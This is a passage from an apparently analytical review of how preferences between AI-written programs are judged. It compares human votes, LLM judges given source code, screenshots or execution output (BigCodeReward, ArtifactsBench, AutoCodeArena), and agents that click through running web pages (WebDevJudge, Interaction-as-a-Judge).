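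Li and colleagues see the original votes as unreliable. Each vote came from one person whose standards nobody had checked, and a vote of "both bad" could hide that one flawed page was clearly better than the other. But the voter was also the person who had asked for the page. If someone wanted a playful design and chose the more playful page, the fact that two software engineers prefer the other one doesn't show that the voter made a mistake. Neither team asked the same people to judge the same pairs again some weeks later, which would be necessary to separate carelessness from taste.

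These figures are not evidence that running the pages made people unusually consistent. Before they had a rubric, Li and colleagues' experts agreed on 65.0% of comparisons between two working web pages, close to the 63% that Zheng and colleagues reported for experts comparing two chatbot answers. Li and colleagues compare that 63% with their rubric-based agreement of over 80%, but the 65.0% is the fairer comparison because Zheng and colleagues' experts had no rubric. Even so, the tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

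### What the rubric changed

A rubric tree is a checklist arranged as a hierarchy. Each request gets its own tree with three main branches: the purpose of the page, its visible elements, and its interactive behaviour. The last branch separates single actions, such as typing into a field, from longer sequences, such as submitting a form and checking that the new entry appears. The branches divide until they reach statements that an annotator can mark as true or false. For a book review site, these might include "the form has a field for the book's rating" and "the user can type into the review box". The results are combined up the tree, so an annotator can compare two pages overall or see where one falls short.

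Writing one tree by hand takes about 20 minutes, not counting research into similar applications, so Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro generate most of them. The generated trees average 30 statements, of which about 16 concern visible elements, 11 concern interactive behaviour and four concern the purpose of the page. When a request named a real application, some generated trees were more detailed than the human-written ones. When a request was vaguer, the generated trees sometimes included criteria that were too narrow or too broad.

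The team tested the method on 50 pairs. Two annotators using hand-written trees agreed on 92.0% of them, ties included. A third annotator judged the same pairs using generated trees and reached 90.0% agreement. The team then used generated trees for the rest of the benchmark, where agreement on a sample was 89.7%.

Everybody ran the pages in both rounds, so running them cannot explain the rise in agreement from 65% to 92%. The obvious explanation is the shared criteria, and the gain is too large to be chance, even with only 50 pairs. However, nearly all of it came from the rubric helping annotators decide when to call a tie. Disagreements between a tie and a winner fell from roughly 30 in 100 pairs to two or three in 50 with the hand-written trees. Annotators still picked opposite winners on one or two of the 50 pairs, about the same rate as before.

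Some of that improvement may have come from a simpler instruction in the annotation guidelines, which told people to state a preference whenever they noticed an important difference instead of defaulting to a tie. If the annotators already had this rule during the test on 50 pairs, it could have removed many disagreements without any checklist. Practice may also have made them more consistent, since they had already discussed, or at least encountered, the same kind of task.

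The guidelines also changed what the verdicts measure. Annotators had to judge from actual use, put working features ahead of appearance unless the request emphasised design, and use the rubric to decide difficult cases. These rules are sensible for a benchmark, but they meant that annotators were partly judging which page better met a specification instead of which one they preferred. Two people following the same rules can agree with each other and still disagree with the person who asked for the page. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may reflect the biases of a particular professional group.

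Nobody tested the rubric on people who had only read the source code. More than half of its statements concern visible elements, and an experienced developer could check many of those in the code. Running the pages would have added little to consistency if readers with a rubric also agreed 90% of the time, but a lot if they agreed only 70% of the time.

### Studies of reading and running

Zhuo and colleagues cite three earlier works as confirmation that people often misjudge whether code is correct when they don't run it. The most recent appears to be *Evaluating How Novices Utilize Debuggers and Code Execution to Understand Code*, by Hassan, Zeng and Zilles. It is a randomised trial, but it did not randomly assign people to read code or run it.

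The trial took place during a mid-term exam in an introductory Python course at the University of Illinois for students outside computer science and engineering. Each of 421 students had to describe in plain English what a short function did. About half of the tool assignments gave students a box where they could enter inputs and see the outputs. The others gave them a debugger, which steps through a program line by line and shows the values of its variables. Each student's function was also chosen at random from a set of eight.

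Students were more often successful with the input box, which Hassan and colleagues suggest was because it let them test more inputs. As the functions became more complex, students did better with the debugger. Every student could run the code in some way, so the trial shows which kind of execution helps novices most but not how they would have done by reading alone. The paper cites earlier research in which novices understood more complex programs with such tools than from the source alone. That supports the idea that running code helps people understand it, although these were beginners trying to explain a function, not people choosing between two finished apps.

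One of the exam's functions shows how running code can help or mislead. The function finds the largest number in a list and reverses its digits. Given 12 and 5, it returns 21 and 5, which makes its purpose fairly easy to guess. Given 7 and 5, it returns the list unchanged, so a student who tried only that input might conclude that the function does nothing.

Hassan and Zilles (2022) observed the same difficulty directly in *On Students’ Ability to Resolve their own Tracing Errors through Code Execution*. Some students misunderstood a piece of code but still predicted its output correctly. None of them corrected the misunderstanding afterwards, whichever tool they used, presumably because the output matched their predictions. When an error did affect the output, students still had to interpret what the tool displayed.

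Running code corrects a voter's mistaken judgement only when someone tries an input that exposes the mistake and the voter notices the result. For example, if a model tests its sorting function only on lists without duplicates, a voter who wrongly believes that the function handles duplicates will still believe it after seeing those tests run.

In the experiment by Ferdowsi and colleagues, both groups could again run the code, but one saw runtime values continuously while the other had to press an ordinary Run button. People with the continuous display spent less of their time in the panel where they read the suggestions. The medians were 14% against 30% on a data-analysis task, and 25% against 37% on a text-processing task, though only the first difference was statistically significant. People seem to have relied more on running the code, and read less, when running it took no effort.

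In three of the six failures in that experiment, people ran out of time before working out which suggestions were correct. One person ran all five suggestions and added a print statement to each, but had to keep editing and rerunning the code and lost track of which ones had looked promising. Another saw the output of only one suggestion, because the others didn't end by printing their results. A platform that only offers a Run button may therefore benefit less from execution than one that shows both results on the screen.

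Confidence was also unreliable. On the text-processing task, where all five suggestions were wrong, people with the Run button were, if anything, more confident that their final code worked on the given input. Their median answer was "strongly agree", compared with "agree" in the other group, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.097).

In the NASA experiment described earlier, people who read code found more faults than people who tested it. So the few controlled studies of people had different results depending on whether the task was to explain a function, check a suggestion or find defects. None of these studies measured which of two programs people preferred.

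### What a controlled test would involve

Running AI-written programs plausibly makes people's preferences between them more reliable, especially for visual programs. But no published experiment seems to have tested this by randomly assigning people to read or run the same pairs of programs and comparing their preferences.

BigCodeArena's public data would be a good starting point. Researchers could select pairs from all six of its topics, so that algorithms and data analysis have as much weight as games and websites. They could show each pair under three conditions: source code only, running programs only, or both. The third condition matters because voters on the platform can see both. All participants would have the same time limit, verdict options and instructions about ties.

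Each participant should judge some pairs under each condition, but never the same pair twice, since a person who has used a program would remember it when reading the code. Rotating the conditions this way would keep an unusually strict or careless participant from affecting only one condition. At least two people would have to judge each pair under each condition to measure agreement. Pairs in which a program fails to start should stay in the sample, with separate results, because execution probably helps most with them.

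The experiment should also give a rubric to half of the participants in each condition, to separate the effect of running the code from the effect of shared criteria. WebDevJudge could not separate these effects because all its annotators ran the pages.

Such a study would be feasible. If people who only read the code agree 65% of the time and people who run it agree 75%, the study would need roughly 330 pairs per condition, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With two people per pair and ten minutes per judgement, comparing the two conditions would take at most 220 hours of participants' time. For comparison, BigCodeArena's relabelling may have taken up to 157 hours. Detecting a five-point difference would take much longer, since it requires about 1,400 pairs per condition.

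Higher agreement would not by itself show that one condition produces better judgements. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, warns that participants may find shortcuts that let them complete a task without understanding the code. People who only read the code might all prefer the longer program or the one with tidier comments. They would then agree closely, perhaps more closely than people who used the programs and found different strengths and weaknesses.

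The researchers would therefore need something else to compare the verdicts with. A second vote by people who had run the code would favour the running condition, because both groups would have seen the same evidence. It would be better to have the person who made the request use both programs for their original purpose for several days and then choose one. For requests with a clear right answer, hidden tests could measure correctness separately.

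A voting platform could run a simpler version with its own visitors. It would ask a random group to vote after reading the code and again after running it, and count how many change their minds. Some visitors might stick with their first choice to appear consistent, so a second group should vote only after running the programs. If the two groups' final votes differed, the early vote had influenced the later one, and that count would not reliably measure what execution adds.

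## Automatic judges with and without execution output

Zhuo and colleagues ran a version of the read-or-run experiment with language models instead of people. In BigCodeReward, a benchmark built from BigCodeArena's votes, 15 LLM judges compared the same pairs of programs, once seeing only the source code and once also seeing what happened when the programs ran. The researchers counted how often each judge's verdict matched the human vote.

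The benchmark uses all 4,731 votes behind the platform's ranking. A judge receives the user's messages, joined into one request, and the code from each model's final answer. In the condition with execution output, the judge also receives any printed text, error messages and screenshots. The judge must answer A, B or tie, and a "both bad" vote counts as a tie, so random guessing would match about a third of the votes.

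### Fifteen judges on the same votes

Accuracy rose for 13 of the 15 judges when they saw the output. The table gives eight of them, in percent.

| Judge | Accuracy, source only | Accuracy, with output | Macro F1, source only | Macro F1, with output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 | 48.9 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3 | 64.5 | 44.0 | 50.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7 | 64.1 | 46.7 | 48.9 |
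| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.9 | 62.2 | 46.1 | 53.2 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 44.2 | 46.2 | 38.4 | 41.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9 | 48.0 | 44.8 | 39.5 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 | 46.7 | 39.6 |

GPT-4o gained the most, 9.2 percentage points, matching about 435 more votes. Three open models (Kimi-VL, MiMo-VL and GLM-4.5V) gained only about two points each, and sampling error could account for much of that.

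Macro F1 shows whether a judge handles all three verdicts well. For each verdict, precision is the share of the judge's answers that were right, and recall is the share of the human votes for that verdict that the judge found. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for A, B and tie, so ties count for a third of the score however rare they are. The invented judge in the first section's table of 100 pairs had an accuracy of 66%. Its F1 is 0.72 for A, 0.72 for B and only 0.35 for ties, because it found 6 of the 24 ties, and its macro F1 is therefore 0.60. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with execution output had almost the same accuracy, 64.1%, but a macro F1 of 48.9%, so it must have done much worse on at least one verdict, most likely ties. It ranks third of the 15 judges by accuracy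 and joint ninth by macro F1.

Macro F1 rose for the same 13 judges, so the improvement doesn't come only from better guesses about the most common verdict.

The choice of judge mattered more than whether it saw the output. Accuracy from source code alone ranged from 44.2% to 59.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched more votes without the output than five other judges did with it. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both conditions. Part of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advantage might be bias towards its own programs, which it sometimes judged because it was one of the ten models on the platform. However, GPT-4o also sometimes judged its own programs, and it did poorly without the output.

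The best judge scored 66.2%, while the experts matched 80.4% and 86.0% of the original votes. The real gap is probably smaller, because the experts' figures involve almost no ties.

The two InternVL3 models show that adding execution output can make a judge worse. The larger one lost 17.1 points on web design and 20.5 on creative coding. On problem solving, where the output is mostly text, it gained 3.8 points and the smaller model gained 4.9, so these models seem to have trouble with screenshots. Zhuo and colleagues published the verdicts on six example pairs. In three of them, InternVL3-38B chose the voter's favourite from the source code, but after seeing the output it switched to a tie in two cases and to the other program in the third.

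### Where the output helped most

Zhuo and colleagues report that execution output helped most with diagrams and games and less with problem solving. Their own figures support this for diagrams but not for problem solving. The next table shows their published accuracies, averaged over the seven proprietary judges.

| Topic | Source only (%) | With output (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram creation | 53.0 | 67.7 | 14.7 |
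| Problem solving | 49.4 | 58.7 | 9.2 |
| Scientific computing | 53.2 | 61.1 | 7.9 |
| Game development | 57.8 | 64.1 | 6.3 |
| Web design | 58.2 | 62.8 | 4.7 |
| Creative coding | 65.0 | 68.4 | 3.4 |

All seven judges gained more on problem solving than on web design, and six of them gained more on problem solving than on games. Of all 15 judges, only Kimi-VL gained more from the execution output on web design than on problem solving. The diagram figure is the least certain because only about 150 pairs belong to that topic, so a gain of 14.7 points is about 22 more correct verdicts per judge.

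Execution output improved the judges' accuracy about twice as much on problem solving as on web pages. This is surprising if output helps mainly by showing results that are hard to imagine from code, since a web page is harder to picture than a sorted list. One reason may be that the judges had more room to improve on problem solving, where they started below 50% and still finished with their lowest accuracy of any topic. Another may be that a single snapshot captures more of some programs than others. The printed result of a short algorithm is often everything the voter saw, and a diagram usually fits into one picture, but for a web page or a game, Zhuo and colleagues gave the judges only the first screenshot.

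The first screenshot of BigCodeArena's event planner, for example, would show an empty form. A judge could use the screenshot to detect an ugly layout or a blank page, but would have to read the code to find out whether the form worked.

Another published example asked for a simulation of fractal growth, in which drifting particles stick to a cluster. Most of the 15 judges agreed with the voter's choice when they saw only the source code, but only five did after seeing the output. The published code for one of the two programs creates a page with three sliders and seems to draw nothing until the user starts the simulation, so the screenshot may well have shown an empty frame. For a path-finding program, every judge that returned an answer disagreed with the voter both with and without the output. These examples show that output can lead judges to disagree with the voter or make no difference,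 but six selected examples can't establish how often either happens.

Unlike the judges, voters also saw the whole conversation, including earlier versions of the program and the models' explanations. The judging template has places for the code, printed text, errors and screenshot, but none for an explanation, even though the instructions list explanation among the criteria.

### A difference in the instructions

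The two conditions of BigCodeReward differ in their prompts as well as in whether the judge receives execution output. The source-only prompt tells the judge to concentrate on code quality, structure and theoretical correctness. The other prompt tells it to consider the printed results and the visual rendering together with the code.

A source-only judge that follows its instructions might choose the tidier program, even if it could tell from the code that most users would prefer the other one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking a question closer to the one voters answered. The main criterion in both prompts, however, is that the program should implement every requested feature accurately, without additions or omissions. Voters could prefer a program for other reasons, such as a playful design or an extra feature they liked.

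A cleaner comparison would use the same prompt in both conditions and leave the output fields empty in one. It could also ask the source-only judge to predict which program the user would prefer after trying both. The published results include neither test, so GPT-4o's 9.2-point gain reflects the combined effect of the output and the new instructions. The drop in InternVL3's accuracy is easier to attribute to the screenshots, because the new instructions should have helped.

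### Code, screenshots and captions compared

*ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to separating the effect of the evidence. It compares code with code plus output, and also includes conditions without the code.

The benchmark has 1,825 requests for visual programs such as games, web apps, simulations and drawings. An automatic judge scores each program separately on a checklist of ten items worth ten points each, five on what a user sees and five on the code. A language model drafts the checklist for each request, and people revise it. The drafting is guided by an example checklist for an online chess game. On one item, a program gets no points if the basic interaction is missing, five if the pieces only move, and ten if the game includes all the rules, with special moves such as castling. Other items cover reconnecting players who drop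 out and page spacing.

The software runs each program in a sandbox and takes three screenshots. According to the main text, these come before, during and after a scripted interaction, but the limitations section describes them as taken at fixed intervals. The difference matters for programs that respond only to clicks, such as a chess game, because without any interaction all three screenshots would look the same.

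To validate the judge, several experienced front-end engineers scored the programs that six models had written for each of 280 requests. The median of their scores served as the correct answer. Six programs form 15 pairs, so the study covers 4,200 pairs in all. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the judge's scores put a pair in the same order as the engineers' scores did:

| What the judge saw | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
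|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 61.8% | 72.4% | 79.1% |
| Code and one screenshot | 68.1% | 76.3% | 87.1% |
| Code and several screenshots | 71.3% | 79.4% | 91.0% |
| Code and captions | 66.1% | – | 81.7% |
| Screenshots only | – | – | 74.9% |
| Captions only | – | – | 70.6% |

Every judge did better with one screenshot, and better still with more. Gemini's disagreements with the engineers fell from 20.9% of pairs to 9.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained 9.5 points here and 7.5 in BigCodeReward, which used different programs, different people and a direct comparison instead of a checklist. Two designs this different rarely share the same flaw, so this is the best evidence that execution output helps a judge of this kind.

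Captions, which are written descriptions of the screenshots, raised Gemini's accuracy by only 2.7 points, compared with 11.9 for the screenshots themselves. A caption can include a page's menu and six cards, but it will often omit the uneven spacing that made an engineer deduct points. Captions are still useful for judges that cannot accept images. The text-only model Qwen3-32B improved from 64.1% to 68.8% with them.

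Gemini did worse with screenshots alone (74.9%) than with code alone (79.1%), and far worse than with both. For these programs, the best judging method combines running the code with reading it. Screenshots can show that a chess board overflows the window, but unless one of them captures a castling move, the judge has to read the code to find out whether the program allows castling.

However, the checklist makes the code and screenshots seem more necessary than they are. Five of its ten items concern the code, so a judge without the code has to guess at those. A judge without screenshots has to guess at much of the other half. If judges had only had to decide which program a user would enjoy more, removing the code might have mattered less.

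The reference scores also differ from BigCodeArena's votes. Each is the median of several professionals' scores, which reduces the effect of individual taste, and no engineer was judging an answer to their own request. This probably makes the scores easier to predict than a single visitor's vote, which would explain part of the gap between Gemini's 91.0% and the 66.2% that the best judge reached on BigCodeReward. BigCodeReward also required judges to predict ties.

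### What agreement between rankings adds

Zhang and colleagues also compared their full ranking of models with WebDev Arena's and report 94.4% consistency. WebBench, an older benchmark that doesn't use screenshots in this way, scored 69.4%. The measure adds up how many places each model moves between the two rankings and compares the total with the largest possible total. Two unrelated rankings would score about 33% on average, so 69.4% indicates weaker agreement than it would if unrelated rankings scored zero.

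Both percentages would fit a comparison of 12 models, where two rankings can differ by at most 72 places in total. The *ArtifactsBench* ranking would then differ from the human one by 4 places, as if two pairs of neighbouring models had swapped, and WebBench's would differ by 22. The *ArtifactsBench* ranking is close to the human one, but the comparison with WebBench doesn't show how much the screenshots contributed, because WebBench also has different tasks. Repeating the *ArtifactsBench* ranking with a judge that sees only the code would show this.

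The judge, which also reads the code, placed OpenAI's o3-mini slightly higher than human voters did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to o3-mini's extensible, robust and fast code, and present it as an advantage of the judge because people who only use a page can't see such qualities. It may be an advantage for finding good software, but it's an error when predicting what people prefer, and the judge would be less likely to make it without the code.

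The choice of judge can also change the order at the top of a ranking. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own programs at 56.8 and those of Claude 4 Sonnet at 55.8, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave Claude 78.9 and Gemini 71.0. Zhang and colleagues regard Gemini as the more discerning judge, but a preference for its own style would produce the same result. Any such preference can't have been overwhelming, because the later release of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave GPT-5 a score of 72.6 and itself only 57.7.

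### AutoCodeArena and the limits of an imperfect judge

AutoCodeArena uses the findings from BigCodeReward to rank new models without human voters. Zhuo and colleagues selected 600 requests from BigCodeArena, in proportion to how often users had asked about each topic. Each model answers all 600, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares each answer with a fixed baseline answer from GPT-4.1. A model that scores 50% is therefore as good as GPT-4.1 by the judge's ratings.

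The programs run in a local sandbox that saves any charts and takes screenshots of web apps. The judge looks at the output first, then chooses among five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". Its instructions vary by topic. For example, they give the most weight to interface design for web pages and to correctness and efficiency for problem solving.

The instructions also require the judge to ignore failures caused by the sandbox, such as a missing package or an incompatible environment, and to read the code to decide whether it would have worked. This is fairer to the model that wrote the code, but human voters probably don't make the same allowance. It also depends on the judge's ability to tell sandbox failures from errors in the code, which Zhuo and colleagues didn't measure separately.

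GPT-5 came first by a clear margin, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tied for second. Kimi-K2, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-Coder led the open models. All of these models are from 2025, so the ranking is mainly interesting as a test of the method.

On BigCodeReward, the judge in this ranking matched 62.2% of human votes. That may seem too low to rank anything, but random errors partly cancel out over 600 requests. Suppose that there are no ties, that people would prefer a model to the baseline in a share $q$ of cases, and that the judge agrees with them with probability $a$, whichever program they chose. The judge will then report a win rate of

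$$w = aq + (1-a)(1-q) = (1-a) + (2a-1)q$$

As long as $a$ is above 0.5, a model with a higher $q$ also has a higher $w$, so the ranking stays the same, but the differences shrink. The 62.2% figure includes missed ties, so the judge's accuracy in picking winners is probably higher. If it is 75%, a reasonable guess for illustration, a model that people would prefer 70% of the time gets a reported win rate of 60%. On the usual Elo scale, its lead over GPT-4.1 falls from about 147 points to 70.

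AutoCodeArena can support a claim that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4.1, but it can't establish the order of models with similar scores. Each model answers 600 requests. If we ignore the fact that all models answer the same ones, two reported win rates near 60% must differ by about 5.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With a judge that is 75% accurate, this corresponds to a real difference of about 11 points in human preference. With a perfect judge, a real difference of about 5 points would be enough.

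More requests would solve this problem only if the judge's errors were random. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet favours long programs, a model that writes long programs will gain on every batch of requests. A bias that adds 5 points to that model's reported win rate would look like a real advantage of 10 points. The published confidence intervals come from resampling the comparisons, so they don't account for systematic errors. Zhuo and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the ranking to prevent it from favouring its own programs, but they kept four other Claude models, including the two that shared second place. They didn't correct for any preference the judge might have for programs by related models.

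Only three of the ranked models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o3-mini) had also received human votes on BigCodeArena, too few to usefully check the ranking. *ArtifactsBench* offers some outside support. It used different requests and a Gemini model as judge, but GPT-5 also came first there by a wide margin, followed by Claude Opus 4.1.

### Criteria that output may not change

Some disagreements between people and judges have causes other than missing output. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on developers' choices in three settings: short completions from Copilot Arena, coding answers from Chatbot Arena, and edits that developers had requested for selected code. None of the judges saw execution output. There were no ties, so guessing would be right half the time.

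Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Among cases where a judge made the same choice both times, the best accuracy was 68.1% for completions, 67.4% for chat answers and 56.1% for edits. Judges' choices often changed with the order. GPT-5, for example, was right on 53.4% of its consistent verdicts about edits, but on only 40.8% of all edit pairs. If the second figure counts inconsistent verdicts as errors, as the lower scores suggest, GPT-5 gave inconsistent verdicts on nearly a quarter of the edit pairs.

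Edits are difficult for people too. Mittal and colleagues had annotators judge 30 examples from each setting, and the majority vote matched the original developer's choice on 25 completions, 21 chat answers and 20 edits. Samples of 30 are too small to show precisely how often a judge could match developers, but they suggest that even an excellent judge would disagree with many of their choices.

To find out why judges and developers disagreed, the researchers compiled a list of criteria, such as error handling and clarity. Language models and human annotators proposed the criteria after looking at pairs from each setting. A language model then gave each pair a score $s_i$ on each criterion $i$: −1 if answer A met it better, 1 if B did, and 0 if they were equal. Logistic regression estimated how strongly each criterion influenced the choice. Leaving out any constant term, the model is

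$$\ln \frac{P(\text{B wins})}{P(\text{A wins})} = \sum_i \beta_i s_i$$

Mittal and colleagues fitted the regression separately to the developers' choices and to each judge's verdicts, then compared the coefficients. If the coefficient for longer explanations were 0.8 for a judge and 0.2 for developers, for example, having the longer explanation would multiply an answer's odds of winning by 2.2 with the judge but by only 1.2 with developers.

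Eight criteria showed significant differences across the three settings. For completions, judges put too much weight on whether the code was functional and logically consistent, and too little on whether it was explicit and clear. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they gave too much weight to explanations and too little to whether an answer fitted the developer's particular problem.

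Both completions in one pair calculate, for each day, how long a share price has stayed at or below its current level. The first version handles every day in the same loop. The second, which is longer, sets the first day's value explicitly and starts the loop on the second day. Five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts chose the first version, but the developer chose the second.

If both versions work, running them would probably not have changed the judges' minds, since both would print the same numbers. The developer's reason, as far as the criteria capture it, was the clarity of the text. Output might help indirectly by showing a judge that both versions are correct, so that the judge compares them on other qualities. It might equally lead the judge to call a tie.

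Developers on Copilot Arena, like the judges, choose between completions from the source code, so they had no execution output that the judges lacked. At least in this setting, access to execution output cannot explain the difference in weights.

The regression uses scores assigned by a language model, which may judge clarity differently from a developer. The criteria also overlap, and the estimates are imprecise because each setting has only about 500 pairs. The broad pattern is still plausible because it resembles the o3-mini case in *ArtifactsBench*, where a judge gave more credit for qualities of the code than voters did.

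GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are among the newest judges in any of these experiments, and neither was consistently better than older ones at predicting developers' choices. Newer judges could gain less from execution output if they are better at working out from the source what a program will do, or more if they are better at understanding screenshots. In *ArtifactsBench*, the strongest of the three judges gained the most.

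Researchers could use BigCodeReward's pairs to test directly which disagreements between judges and voters execution removes. They could fit the same regression to each judge's verdicts with and without output, using the same prompt, and see which coefficients move towards those of the voters. If output helps by revealing failures, the weight on correctness should change most, while any excess weight on tidy code or long comments should stay about the same.

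## Automatic judges that operate the program

In a web page's code, markup and styling determine how a button looks, while code called an event handler determines what happens when someone clicks it. A screenshot captures only the look, so a broken button and a working one produce the same picture. Similarly, a single frame of a frozen game looks the same as one from a running game. The screenshots that helped the judges in BigCodeReward and *ArtifactsBench* therefore left out much of what a person could find by using the program.

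Reading the code reveals only some of what a screenshot misses. A judge can see that a button has a handler, but the handler may update a list that the page never redraws. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which describes how the Qwen team judges web pages while training its models, identifies form validation as hard to verify by reading code. It also lists dropdown menus, dialog boxes and content that appears on scroll among the things a static screenshot misses.

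Such faults are common in AI-written pages. Li and colleagues, who built the WebDevJudge benchmark, also assembled 502 small tasks, such as clicking a file name and checking that the file opens, and tried each one on a running page. They judged 223 of the tasks impossible to complete. In 36% of those cases the control was present but didn't work, which a screenshot wouldn't reveal, and in another 31% it was missing, which a screenshot might.

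### From clicks to a verdict

An interacting judge is an automatic judge that uses a record of an agent clicking and typing in the running program. The agent is usually a computer-use agent, a language model that receives screenshots and responds with mouse and keyboard actions.

For BigCodeArena's event planner, the software would open the page and send the agent a picture of the empty form. The agent might click the date field, see a calendar in the next picture, pick a day, type a name and press the button that adds the event. It would then look for the event in the list. The software saves all of this as a trace, which Chi and colleagues, in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, write as

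$$\tau = \big((o_0,\rho_0,a_0),\,(o_1,\rho_1,a_1),\,\dots,\,(o_T,\rho_T,a_T)\big)$$

Here $o_t$ is the screenshot at step $t$, $\rho_t$ is the agent's stated reason for its next action, and $a_t$ is the action. A judge, which can be the same model or a different one, then uses the trace to reach a verdict.

Some systems inspect the page before interacting with it. *Cookie-Bench* (2026) first collects a full-page screenshot, any runtime errors and a list of the interface's elements, which a model uses to give provisional scores. An agent then explores the site, returning to anything suspicious, and provides a recording, selected frames and a summary of the problems it found.

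A language model takes seconds to choose a move, so Chi and colleagues freeze games while the agent chooses and let them run for up to half a second per action. The agent has 30 actions per program, so a session covers at most 15 seconds of play. The visitors whose votes the judge has to predict typically spent about three minutes with the two websites before voting.

### Three ways to choose the actions

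Chi and colleagues compare three strategies for operating a program. In iterative interaction, the agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\tau_{<t}, i)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing actions, $\tau_{<t}$ is the trace so far and $i$ is the instruction, for instance to use the app as a real user might. If the calendar covers the next field, the agent detects this and closes the calendar. Each action requires a model call, so a program can take up to 30 calls.

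One-shot interaction needs a single call. The agent sees the first screenshot and the source code $c$, and plans the whole session in advance:

$$a_{0:T} = \pi(o_0, i, c)$$

The software then performs the actions in order, whatever happens. If the calendar opens somewhere unexpected, the remaining clicks may all land in the wrong place. *The Verification Horizon* nevertheless uses this strategy, on the grounds that step-by-step agents cost too much and their mistakes compound. Its planner also receives a structured list of the page's controls and the keys the page responds to.

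Random interaction chooses actions without a model. The software lists up to 200 visible controls, picks one with equal probability, and enters a stock phrase if it is a text field. It occasionally scrolls down. On a form or dashboard, this will open menus and switch tabs, but it is unlikely to fill in a form sensibly and submit it. Games often have no buttons to list, in which case the software picks from 12 generic actions, such as clicking somewhere or pressing an arrow key.

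| Strategy | Model calls per program | Adapts to what happens | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Up to 30 | Yes | Cost |
| One-shot | 1 | No | One wrong prediction can spoil the rest |
| Random | 0 | Only by listing the controls now on screen | Rarely completes a task with several steps |

Chi and colleagues don't give costs in money, but iterative interaction with both programs in all 6,858 of their pairs takes up to 411,480 model calls before any judging starts, compared with 13,716 for one-shot interaction. They say price mostly limited them to GPT 5.6 Luna, one of the cheaper models, as their agent.

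Cheap models can also be poor judges. *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark with an agent-based evaluator, compared the judgements of three Claude models with those of people on 200 samples. The most expensive model, Opus 4.5, had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with the human judgements. Sonnet 4.5 did consistently worse than Opus, and the cheapest, Haiku 4.5, did much worse.

### The agent pipeline in WebDevJudge

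In October 2025, Li and colleagues published the first of two studies that tested an interacting judge against human preferences. They had 17 language models and one agent pipeline judge the 654 pairs of web pages in WebDevJudge, naming the better page in each pair or calling a tie. Experts had labeled the pairs after using the pages with a checklist.

GPT-4.1 was the best model, matching 70.34% of the labels when it compared both pages directly. People comparing the pages matched 84.56%. The agent pipeline matched just 60.55%, although it was the only automatic judge that could click anything.

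The pipeline was at a disadvantage, however, because it scored each page separately and the preference then came from comparing the scores. Models also did much worse when they scored pages separately. The next table also shows the effect of the criteria, either a five-point rating scale or the same generated checklist that the pipeline used.

| Judge | Method | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
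| GPT-4.1 | Both pages together, rating scale | 70.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | One page at a time, rating scale | 60.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | One page at a time, checklist | 65.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | One page at a time, checklist | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Agent pipeline | One page at a time, checklist | 60.6% | 70.8% |

Most of the ten-point gap between the pipeline and the best judge disappears when both grade each page on its own. In the fairest comparison, with GPT-4.1 using the checklist, the pipeline is 4.5 points behind, or about 29 pairs.

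The pipeline has three stages. A planner turns the request into statements to verify, an executor tries them out, and a summariser combines the results. The executor was UI-TARS-1.5, an agent trained to operate graphical interfaces, and it did not see the source code. It had six steps to find the listed visible elements, five or 15 steps for each statement about behaviour, and 15 for each statement about the page's purpose. With an average checklist, that allows somewhere between 110 and 220 steps per page, several times what Chi and colleagues later gave their agents. The summariser then weighted the pass rates:

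$$S = p_{\text{purpose}} + 3\,p_{\text{visible}} + 2\,p_{\text{behaviour}}$$

Mistakes can happen at each stage. The planner may write a statement so general that both pages pass, or so specific that a good page fails. One checklist asked for a row to rate the "Demonstration", but the page called its equivalent row "Presentation". People accepted it, but the agent and a language model didn't. Even with a sensible statement, the executor may miss the button or misread what happened after the click. Suppose, with invented figures, that the statement is sensible 90% of the time, the agent carries out the task properly 85% of the time, and it reads the outcome correctly 90% of the time. All three would then go right in about 69% of cases.

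The executor probably explains why the pipeline scored 4.5 points below GPT-4.1, since both used the same checklists and the summariser only does arithmetic. Li and colleagues blame planning as well as execution.

The results for each branch of the checklist show that the agent was most useful for judging behaviour. The pipeline matched 55.7% of the labels when it used only the statements about behaviour, compared with 51.1% for visible elements and 39.5% for purpose. A judge that always chose the second page would match 42.2%. The weighting gave half of the total to visible elements, which don't require an agent if a screenshot is enough to check them.

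### What the screenshot added in WebDevJudge

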